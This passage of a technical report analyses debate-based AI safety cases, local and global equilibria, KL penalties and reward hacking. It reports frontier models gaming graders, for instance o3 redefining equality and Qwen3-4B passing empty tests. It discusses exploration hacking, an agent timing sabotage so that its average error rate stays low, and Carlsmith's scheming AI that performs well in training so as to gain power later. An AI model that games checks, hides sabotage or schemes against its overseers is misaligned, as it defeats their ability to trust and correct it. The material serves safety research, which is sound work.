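Every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point, but some local minimax points are not local Nash equilibria. One example is (0, 0) when the payoff is −x² + 5xy − y², the defender chooses x to minimize it, and the attacker chooses y to maximize it. If the attacker stays still, the defender can lower the payoff by moving in either direction, so (0, 0) is not a local Nash equilibrium. But if the defender moves to x = 0.1, the attacker can reply with y = 0.25, which raises the payoff to about 0.05. A defender who expects such replies does better to stay at zero, so (0, 0) is a local minimax point.

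Local tests are popular because they need little information. Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014) note in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* that their test uses only the costs and derivatives at a single point. Confirming a global equilibrium requires comparing it with every alternative strategy, which they consider generally intractable.

### Two games in which the local answer is wrong

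Adding a defender to the one-variable payoff from the start of this report gives:

f(x, y) = x² − y² + y⁴, for x from −1 to 1 and y from −2 to 2.

At (0, 0) the slopes, 2x and −2y + 4y³, are both zero. The curvatures are f_xx = 2 and f_yy = −2, and f_xy is zero, so the point passes the tests for a local Nash equilibrium and for a local minimax point. But the attacker can raise the payoff from 0 to 12 by moving to y = 2. An engineer who nudged both players and resumed training would miss this, because both would return to (0, 0), which would seem to confirm that the defender is safe.

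The global equilibria are (0, 2) and (0, −2). The defender plays x = 0 in both, so the local equilibrium gives the right strategy and only the estimate of the risk is wrong. That can still be a serious mistake, because someone who knew the worst case was 12 might decide not to deploy the system.

In other games, local search also picks the wrong strategy. Jin and colleagues use this example:

f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos(y), here with x from −1 to 1 and y from −2π to 2π.

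If the defender plays x = 0, the attacker can get at most 1, at y = π or y = −π. The attacker can get more than 1 near y = π if x is positive, and near y = −π if x is negative, so the defender's best choice is x = 0. The global minimax points are therefore (0, π) and (0, −π). But at (0, π) the defender's slope is 0.2π, or about 0.63, so the point fails even the first-order test.

Suppose training starts there. With the attacker near π, the defender gains by lowering x, so it lowers x to its limit of −1 while the attacker moves to about y = 2.94. The payoff is now about 0.39, and neither player can gain by a small move. But the attacker can jump to about y = −3.34 and get 1.65. Training has therefore raised the true worst case from 1 to 1.65, even though the measured payoff fell from 1 to 0.39.

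In a two-player game, a complete list of local equilibria may leave out the best strategy. This can't happen when a single player is minimizing a function, because the global minimum is always a local minimum too.

### Which equilibria an algorithm can find

Finding even a local solution can be very hard. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, review what algorithms can do when they learn about f only by querying its value and slopes at chosen points. The number of variables each player controls is d, and the allowed error is ε. A convex function is a concave one turned upside down.

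| Problem | Solution an algorithm can find | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| f convex in x and concave in y | Approximate global equilibrium | Polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| One player, f not convex | Approximate stationary point | At most about 1/ε² |
| f concave in y only | Approximate local solution | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| f neither convex in x nor concave in y | Approximate stationary point | Exponential in d or 1/ε, in the worst case |

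At an approximate stationary point, neither player can improve at a rate of more than ε by moving in any allowed direction. This is a weaker requirement than a local equilibrium, so the hardness result in the last row is strong. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) proved a similar result for games whose rules tie one player's options to the other's. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) extended the hardness to players who choose independently. That result assumes that no efficient algorithm exists for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution and that includes computing Nash equilibria. The exponential bound on queries, published three months later, does not depend on that assumption.

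A single player who follows the slope downhill makes progress at every step, so they can't return to an earlier point. With two players, one player's progress undoes the other's. Suppose one player changes x to lower f = xy while the other changes y to raise it. If they start at (1, 0) and each step is a tenth of the slope, they spiral outwards, and their squared distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0) grows by 1% per step. Better algorithms solve this game, which is convex in x and concave in y, but the 2026 proof rules out an efficient algorithm for games in general. The weights in Balcan and colleagues' adversarial training game also cycled forever.

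These hardness results are worst-case. According to *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026), every known hardness proof for players who choose independently relies on very complicated functions. Nobody has shown that debate training is such a hard case, so the proofs justify asking for evidence that it converges but give little reason to predict failure.

A game may also have no local Nash equilibrium. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek, 2026) gives an example with the payoff (x₁ − x₂)², where each player chooses a number between 0 and 1. The first player wants the numbers far apart, and the second wants them equal. When both numbers are 0.5, the payoff's slope is zero for each player, so this is a first-order equilibrium, which every smooth game of this kind has. But the first player can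 gain 0.0001 by moving 0.01 away, or 0.25 by moving to either end.

Efficient algorithms can do better if the solution may be a distribution over many pairs of strategies, such as those the players used during training. Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games*, prove that simple learning methods can find distributions from which no player gains much, on average, by making certain small changes. If changes have size δ, the methods can limit the gain to the order of δ². Limiting it much further is NP-hard, even with one player. In a smooth game, the gain from a small change is the slope times δ plus a curvature term of order δ², and these methods control only the slope term. Ahunbay (2025), in *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games*, proves a related guarantee for players who all follow their gradients. Neither result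 limits what a player could gain by a large change.

### When checking small deviations is enough

In some games, ruling out gains from small deviations is enough to rule out gains from larger ones. The one-shot deviation principle applies to games in which players take turns and see every earlier move, and to plans that specify a move for every possible situation. If no player in any situation can gain by changing one move and then returning to the plan, no player can gain by changing any number of moves.

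To see why, suppose some set of changes did help a player. From the situation where the last change is made onward, it is the only change, so by assumption it gains nothing and the player can undo it without loss. Repeating this step undoes every change without loss, which contradicts the claim that together they helped.

The argument works only if there is a last change, so either the game must end after a finite number of moves or the distant future must matter less and less. Suppose a player earns 1 by working every day forever and nothing otherwise. A player who never works gains nothing by working for one day, but would gain 1 by working every day.

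The check must also cover every situation, including those the plan never leads to. A debate has a finite number of moves that both sides see, so the principle applies in theory. But nobody can check every possible debate, and training mostly visits the situations that the current systems bring about. The ring attack beat KataGo in the kind of positions that self-play rarely reached. The principle also requires changing one reply at a time, but adjusting a debater's parameters changes its replies in many situations at once.

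Gabriel Carroll proved another result of this kind in 2012, for systems such as auctions in which people report private information. Under Carroll's conditions, if nobody gains by reporting a preference slightly different from their true one, nobody gains by telling a large lie either.

For example, a seller might offer an item on these terms:

| Reported value | Chance of getting the item | Payment |
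|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 100% | 4 |

A buyer who values the item at 4 loses by reporting 6, because the extra 50% chance of getting it is worth 2 and costs 2.5. A buyer who values it at 2 would lose more by moving from a report of 4 to 6, because the same extra chance is worth only 1 to them. That buyer also loses by reporting 4 instead of 2, which gains them 1 and costs 1.5. Reporting 6 instead of 2 combines these two steps, so the buyer loses by that too.

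The proof requires a person's benefit to be linear in their preferences, as it is here, where a chance of getting the item is worth the probability times the item's value. It also requires the set of possible preferences to be convex, so that a straight path of small lies connects any two of them. Carroll extended the result to some other sets of preferences and showed that it fails for sets that are non-convex in a strong sense. The result does not carry over to debate training, where a deviation is a change to a network's parameters and the reward is far from linear in them. The argument also fails for the toy payoff, because the fourth power makes it nonlinear, so moving further from y = 0 can turn a loss into a gain.

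### The debate safety case

A safety case is a developer's step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to prove or measure to rely on debate. They imagine a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research for an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and then sends back a paper. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as fabricated results.

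The central part of the argument has three steps:

1. Training has converged to a local equilibrium.
2. This local equilibrium is also an approximate global equilibrium.
3. In any approximate global equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.

The equilibrium concerns whole policies, so neither system should be able to raise its average reward by switching to any other set of parameters. Buhl and colleagues also require a proof that two systems with realistic computing power can form such an equilibrium.

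For the first step, they would accept evidence that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look at least roughly reasonable. This is fair evidence that the slopes are small. But the players in the toy game also stop improving at (0, 0), and the players in the game (x₁ − x₂)² have zero slopes at a point that is not even a local equilibrium.

The second step has the least support. Buhl and colleagues divide it into three questions:

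- Could training reach a global equilibrium in a reasonable time? They note that algorithms can quickly solve leader-follower games small enough to write out as a table. They call this weak evidence, since debate is not such a game. A system may also know something from long experience that it could defend only with an enormous argument.
- Would training end there, and not at some other equilibrium? They think the main threat is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that would earn high rewards so that training does not reinforce them. They call this "mostly a hunch" and leave the space for evidence blank.
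- Can developers rule out exploration hacking? They say that nobody yet knows how to do so reliably, and call this a major gap.

They also list the possibility that gradient descent gets stuck in a local minimum, and admit that they have no good evidence against it. This possibility deserves more weight than they give it. A critic that has never learned to raise a certain kind of objection may lose nothing as long as the other system rarely makes the false claims that call for it. The critic need not intend to resist training for this to happen. Self-play left KataGo highly exploitable with no sign of such an intention.

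The third step compares debate with an ideal process that would take far too much computation to run. This process would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges check every branch. The developer has to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and then argue that the answers are mostly true. Buhl and colleagues describe several ways the second part could fail. People may share a bias that the debaters learn to exploit. A false argument may survive because a word changes its meaning between two claims that no judge sees together. The result may also be too sensitive to small errors, and here they again leave the evidence blank.

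In the experiments reviewed, debate made judges more accurate when debaters had information that judges lacked. So far, this improvement has not carried over to debates where this advantage was smaller or absent.

Even if all three steps hold, the agent will still make some mistakes. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to settings where a few bad actions can't do much harm, and keep training the agent during use so that its error rate does not rise. But a low average error rate can still allow sabotage. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If errors were independent, the chance of 50 in one run would be less than one in a billion billion. But an agent that behaved perfectly in four runs out of five, and took 50 bad actions in the fifth, would have the same average. Resetting the data centre after every run makes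 it harder to spread a plan over several runs, but the agent could still produce this pattern by choosing at random in each run whether to attempt sabotage.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques, and they use its gaps to decide what to study next.

### What prover-estimator debate proves

The sketch relies on a particular form of debate to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose Alice, the first system, claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. Both systems can tell from a fast test that the claim is false, but neither can find a factor. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but Bob, the second system, does not know which. If he guesses, Alice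 divides that range into ten again. After five rounds, Bob's chance of having guessed right every time is one in 100,000, so Alice almost always wins with a false claim.

In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Alice picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. In the example, Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says that an estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. To gain on average, she would have to know more than Bob about where the flaw is. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Rewards grow from round to round so that an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses.

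The main theorem has two parts. The first concerns an honest Alice who can answer every claim in her own argument and whose argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each claim has at most a chance e of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × e of being wrong. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. A proof with 100 steps, all essential, has a ρ of 100. If the argument has d levels below the original question, honest Alice can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. The paper's first version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem incorrect, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

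The second part limits the payoff Alice can get by lying. For every strategy she might use, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, an honest Alice gets at least 1/64, while an Alice who is right 60% of the time gets only slightly more than 0.6/64 against that strategy. This limit holds even if her arguments are unstable, so instability can make the protocol reject true answers but does not help false ones.

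This Bob needs more computation than Alice by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. That term is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only for small q. A bigger problem is that the theorem provides no practical way to train Bob. Its proof builds him by a form of gradient descent that needs the correct answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say nobody could run it. The result supports Buhl and colleagues' claim that suitable systems exist, but it leaves open whether training would find them.

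A second theorem assumes an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, which is a global minimax point with a small tolerance. Alice commits to a strategy first, Bob's reply is nearly the best he could make, and no other strategy would earn Alice much more once Bob had replied to it. If Alice can nearly always find a stable argument whose claims she can answer, then at this equilibrium she gives the correct answer more than 1 − 5ε of the time.

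To guarantee 95% accuracy, ε must be 0.01. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, the players' payoffs must be within 0.01/64, or about 0.00016, of the best they could get, on a scale from −1 to 1. At d = 9, the tolerance shrinks to about 0.00000001. Measuring a payoff that precisely would take a very large number of debates, even if someone knew the best strategies to compare with.

The proof compares the actual Bob with the special Bob from the first theorem, and the actual Alice with an honest one. Either alternative may have completely different parameters from the trained system, but a local equilibrium only rules out gains from small parameter changes. The theorem therefore does not apply if training has reached only a local equilibrium.

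Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice's average payoff shows whether training has succeeded. A low payoff does show a problem, because an honest Alice with stable arguments would earn more against any Bob. But Alice may earn a high payoff either because she is honest or because Bob is too weak to catch her. The limit on dishonest payoffs applies only when Bob plays nearly as well as the theorem shows he could.

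They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply. Jin and colleagues' results partly support this. As the second player's steps become much larger than the first player's, the stable end points of gradient training become exactly the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. If the second player could find a nearly best reply every time, the first player would approach a stationary point of the true worst-case payoff. Either outcome is better than what equal steps guarantee, but Alice could still get stuck at a local optimum.

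### Exploration guarantees

Buhl and colleagues want to close the gap between local and global equilibrium with exploration guarantees, which are evidence that a model is not missing high rewards from strategies it has not tried. A developer only has to show that the model could gain little more under a known reward. Nobody has to define or detect deception, which Buhl and colleagues see as a major advantage. The reward must be sound, because exploring more under a bad reward can make the model worse.

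Nobody has such a guarantee yet. One idea is to use the best of many answers from a trusted model to estimate what more exploration should have achieved. Another is to train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Researchers might also look inside the network for signs that more data would change its rewards unusually strongly.

The most familiar proposal is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was already playing well. Tseng and colleagues tested Go defences this way and found weaknesses that earlier adversaries had missed. But the new Bob may fail only because he searched too little, and if he starts from the old Bob's parameters, he may miss the same strategies.

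Some models may also explore too little by design. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that researchers can make language models under-explore during training. A flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence of equilibrium unless the developer knows which strategies the model tried.

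## Keeping a trained model statistically close to its starting point

Exploring more under a flawed reward can make a model worse, and rewards for open-ended tasks nearly always have flaws. Developers commonly guard against this by limiting how far training moves the model. They start from a model whose behaviour they know, reward it for better answers, and subtract a penalty that grows as its answers become statistically different from the starting model's. This keeps typical behaviour close to what it was, but a rare behaviour can still become thousands of times more common.

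### A learned reward and a penalty for moving away

In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers from the starting model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The gap between two answers' scores usually determines the predicted probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring one, so a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores. But the reward model has learned only from answers like the starting model's, so its scores become less reliable as the language model's answers change. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the main purpose of the penalty for moving away from the starting model as limiting the damage from such errors.

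The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Write π₀(x) for the probability that the starting model gives answer x, and π(x) for the trained model's probability:

KL(π‖π₀) = sum over x of π(x) · log[π(x)/π₀(x)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If two answers were equally likely before training and one of them is 70% likely afterward, the divergence is 0.7 · log(1.4) + 0.3 · log(0.6), or about 0.082 nats.

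With r(x) for the score and β for the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise:

(average of r(x) under π) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The best possible model has a simple formula, in which Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proves that the objective is highest when π equals π*. The proof rewrites the objective as β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*), where the first term does not depend on π and the KL divergence is never negative. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. An answer with zero probability under the starting model stays impossible, but language models give almost every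 answer some tiny probability.

### What a small distance still allows

Suppose the starting model does something once in a million answers, and training raises this to once in a hundred. The divergence is:

0.01 · log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

This is the same distance as in the two-answer example, where a 50% chance became 70%. If the reward model wrongly gives the rare answer a score of 10,000 and the other answers average zero, the average score rises by about 100.

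By Pinsker's inequality, a limit of 0.082 nats prevents any behaviour from becoming more than about 20 percentage points more or less likely. That is useful for common behaviour, but the rare answer can still become 10,000 times as common, because a KL limit applies to an average over answers, unlike a norm ball, which limits every change to an image. Making the answer rarer to begin with helps little, because the KL divergence needed to raise it to a given frequency grows only with the logarithm of the increase. If the starting model gave it once in a trillion answers, raising it to once in a hundred would take 0.22 nats.

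A stronger penalty could suppress the rare answer, but only by preventing almost all learning. β would have to be about 1,085 to keep that answer at 1% in the best possible model. If one ordinary answer then scored one point higher than another, their relative odds would change by less than 0.1%.

### True reward that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the best-known measurements of how reward models fail under training. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90% of these labels. The team then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller reward models and tracked the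 scores given by both the smaller models and the 6-billion-parameter model.

The true score, as the large model judged it, first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted one curve for reinforcement learning and one for best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and constants a and b fitted separately for each method, the true score is:

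- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The second returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The decline was slower with larger reward models. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

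These curves support staying close, since the true score improved at first. But a developer needs the true score to find the peak. Reinforcement learning also used much more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. At a given distance, models trained with the KL penalty had about the same true score as models trained without it, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result for the penalty may depend on their settings, and that reward models may share errors, in which case a large reward model would miss some of the mistakes that people would notice.

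### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues prove that a whole class of reward errors, those with heavy-tailed distributions, creates the same problem as the rare answer worth 10,000 points. They split the measured reward into the true value plus an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a threshold t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. Financial returns are a familiar example, with occasional gains and losses far larger than usual.

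Their proof raises the total probability of all answers scoring above t to c/t, for some chosen number c. Each of these answers scores more than t, so together they add at least about c to the average. Suppose the starting model exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and let c be 100:

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding it, before | Chance, after | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 0.22 |
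| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.01% | 0.0031 |
| 100 million | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0001% | 0.00004 |

The average measured reward rises by about 100 or more in every row, while the distance shrinks towards zero. The same argument works for any c, so with a heavy-tailed reward, a model can gain any amount of measured reward at a tiny distance. If the true value has a light tail, its average cannot rise noticeably at such a distance, so almost all of the gain in measured reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

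Light tails prevent this. If the chance of exceeding t is e^(−t), the same change requires close to 100 nats at any high threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that limiting KL then also limits the measured reward, and that the possible gain shrinks to zero as KL does. If the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the optimal model's true value grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty. The optimal model multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), which here is the product of a factor for true value and a factor for error, so it favours good answers as well as overrated ones.

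Independence between the reward model's errors and answer quality is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward model makes errors only on answers of middling quality, and the errors average zero at every level of quality. The errors have light tails, but the highest scores come almost entirely from middling answers, so selecting for ever higher scores eventually produces answers no better than the starting model's average. They think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall.

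Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out whether real reward models have heavy tails. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, as did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The team also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. Using the best of them 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the starting model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

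This is encouraging, but samples of this size reveal little about very rare answers. If an overrated answer came up once in a million texts, a sample of 16,000 would miss it about 98% of the time. The search also covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. The theorem proves only that harmful models exist a small distance from the starting model, not that training finds them. Developers can rule out this failure by capping the reward, though a cap can distort the task. For example, a trading program with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

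### Why staying close often works

Models trained by reinforcement learning tend to stay near their starting point even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy answers it is given. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities.

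The reason seems to be that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and two different right answers 30% and 10% of the time. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the proportions of the other two, they become 75% and 25%. The trained model is then 0.92 nats from the original, closer than any other model that is always right. Supervised training on examples that all use the rarer right answer moves the model 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest fully correct model.

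The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% across the language models. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised training in the image experiment with the correct labels closest to the starting model's outputs, the model forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own answers, and finds that refreshing those answers once per pass through the data is enough to gain much of that advantage.

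Shenfeld and colleagues provide good evidence that keeping a trained model statistically close to its starting point preserves its ordinary abilities, though they have not tested this on the largest models and do not know why it holds. Their results are weaker evidence about rare failures, because a model that misbehaves once in a hundred answers could still score nearly as well on benchmarks.

### Distances that penalise rare events

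Other measures of distance are much more sensitive to rare events. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π/π₀ under the trained model, minus 1. Raising a 50% chance to 70% and raising the one-in-a-million answer to one in a hundred give about the same KL divergence, but the chi-squared divergence is 0.16 for the first change and about 100 for the second.

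Laidlaw and colleagues use this distance to prove a lower bound on the true reward. Let r be the correlation between measured and true reward under the starting model's behaviour, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the starting model:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [measured gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

When r is 0.8 and the measured gain is 1, a χ² of 1 means the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound is −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

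The bound also handles the overrated answer correctly, as long as the developer knows r. Suppose the reward model is perfect on all other answers, whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the overrated answer is actually average. Its rare but enormous scores reduce r to about 0.1 and raise the standard deviation of the measured reward to about 10. The measured gain and the penalty term then cancel almost exactly, so the bound on the true gain is about zero. But a developer who estimated r from 16,000 answers would probably miss the overrated one and conclude that r is 1. The recommended penalty would then be zero, because it is proportional to √(1 − r²). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also uses this penalty as its starting point.

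The usual penalty compares the actions two models choose in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues also change this, comparing instead how often the models reach each situation and take each action there, because small differences in action can add up when each action affects the next situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a controller gave slightly less insulin at each step than the original. Its actions stayed close to the original's, but glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

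The table gives the median true reward in five test environments, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Task | Starting model | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
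| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Any penalty was far better than none. Without one, the traffic controller raised the average speed by blocking a motorway's entry ramps, so that cars on the motorway moved freely while the rest waited indefinitely. The last two columns differ in both the distance measure and what it compares. For glucose, nearly all the improvement came from comparing situations as well as actions, since KL scored −48.9 when it compared both. For tomatoes, switching to chi-squared mattered more, since KL scored only 6.86 when it compared both. For the chatbot, chi-squared had a small advantage over KL. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify only because they knew the true reward.

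All these methods assume the starting model is a good reference. If it imitates a trusted person, it may still give some probability to things the person would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes a pessimistic imitator that withholds probability from anything the person might never do. Staying close to this imitator is at least as restrictive as staying close to the person, but the model may often have to ask for help.

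*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty on distance from the starting model with a penalty on steep gradients during training, on the theory that reward errors often form sharp peaks. This did better than a KL penalty in the paper's experiments with language models, but it can't detect a broad region where the reward is wrong everywhere.

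### Reward hacking in recent models

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports tests of OpenAI's o3. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks, but in every run on one task from another set, where it could see the scoring code. In one case it changed what "equal" meant in the program, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeded. METR notes that models earn no reward in such tests, so the cheating is indirect evidence of what they learned in training.

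Instructions did little to reduce cheating on one task that METR tested. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results. The cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only the intended methods. Each rate comes from only 20 attempts, so the differences are weak evidence that the prompts had different effects.

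Rogero also describes more recent cases. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark. During training at OpenAI, models exploited an internal software system for more than two months before the company noticed. OpenAI patched the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way to exploit it. Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often.

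A reward error can also have a much milder effect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins often. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the personality's prompt. An occasional extra word barely changes a model's overall distribution, so a KL limit could easily allow it.

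None of these reports gives a KL divergence, so they cannot show whether a penalty failed or the developers never used one. Ackermann and colleagues note that some developers have recently dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, because it slows training and may not improve the results.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested the penalty directly. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a flawed grader that accepted any test the model wrote for itself, even an empty one. They also tried a narrower penalty, which applied only to the model's answers without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation), while the training itself used one. The table gives results under the training prompt, and the last column gives the cheating rate under a prompt that forbade it:

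| Training | Correct solutions | Cheating | Cheating when forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrower KL penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The ordinary penalty stopped the cheating but lost most of the improvement in accuracy, while the narrower penalty kept most of that improvement. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the ranking of the two penalties is less certain than the drop in cheating. This was a relatively easy case for a penalty because cheating received no more reward than a correct solution. With a reward model that has heavy-tailed errors, the reward for cheating could be far higher.

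## Whether training finds nearby goals and agents search nearby plans

Developers use a KL penalty to keep a model near its starting point during training. Some arguments about AI alignment assume that the model would stay nearby even without the penalty, because gradient descent moves in small steps. Others treat training as a draw from all the models that fit the data. People also disagree about whether trained agents would consider a few sensible plans or search all possible plans for the one they rate highest.

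### Small steps towards a scheming goal

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a scheming AI as one that performs well in training to gain power later. Such an AI needs situational awareness, which includes understanding how its developers train it, and a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period over which training rewards it. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at roughly 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed, situationally aware AI that is somewhat better than people at most things.

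One reason to expect less scheming is that gradient descent may be unable to build it:

1. Gradient descent makes tiny changes to a model, each in a direction that raises reward.
2. A scheming goal raises reward only once it is complete, when the model both wants something in the long term and works out that high reward now will help it get there.
3. A partly built scheming goal therefore earns nothing extra, and the gradient does not point towards it.

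*Conclusion:* gradient descent will not turn a model into a schemer to raise its reward.

Carlsmith discusses Evan Hubinger's example of a model that wants gold coins during the episode. If it came to want gold coins for all time, it would have a reason to please its trainers until it could collect coins freely. The descriptions of the two goals differ only in the time limit. But gradient descent needs a series of small changes that each raise reward, and a model that cares only slightly about later coins may put less effort into getting coins during the episode.

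Carlsmith considers this a fairly strong objection, but adds that a space with enough dimensions may contain a way round the obstacle. The toy payoff −y² + y⁴ can illustrate this. Gradient ascent that starts near y = 0 never crosses the dip to reach the payoff of 12 at y = 2. Now add a second variable z, from 0 to 1, and change the payoff to:

−(1 − 2z) · y² + y⁴ + 0.1z

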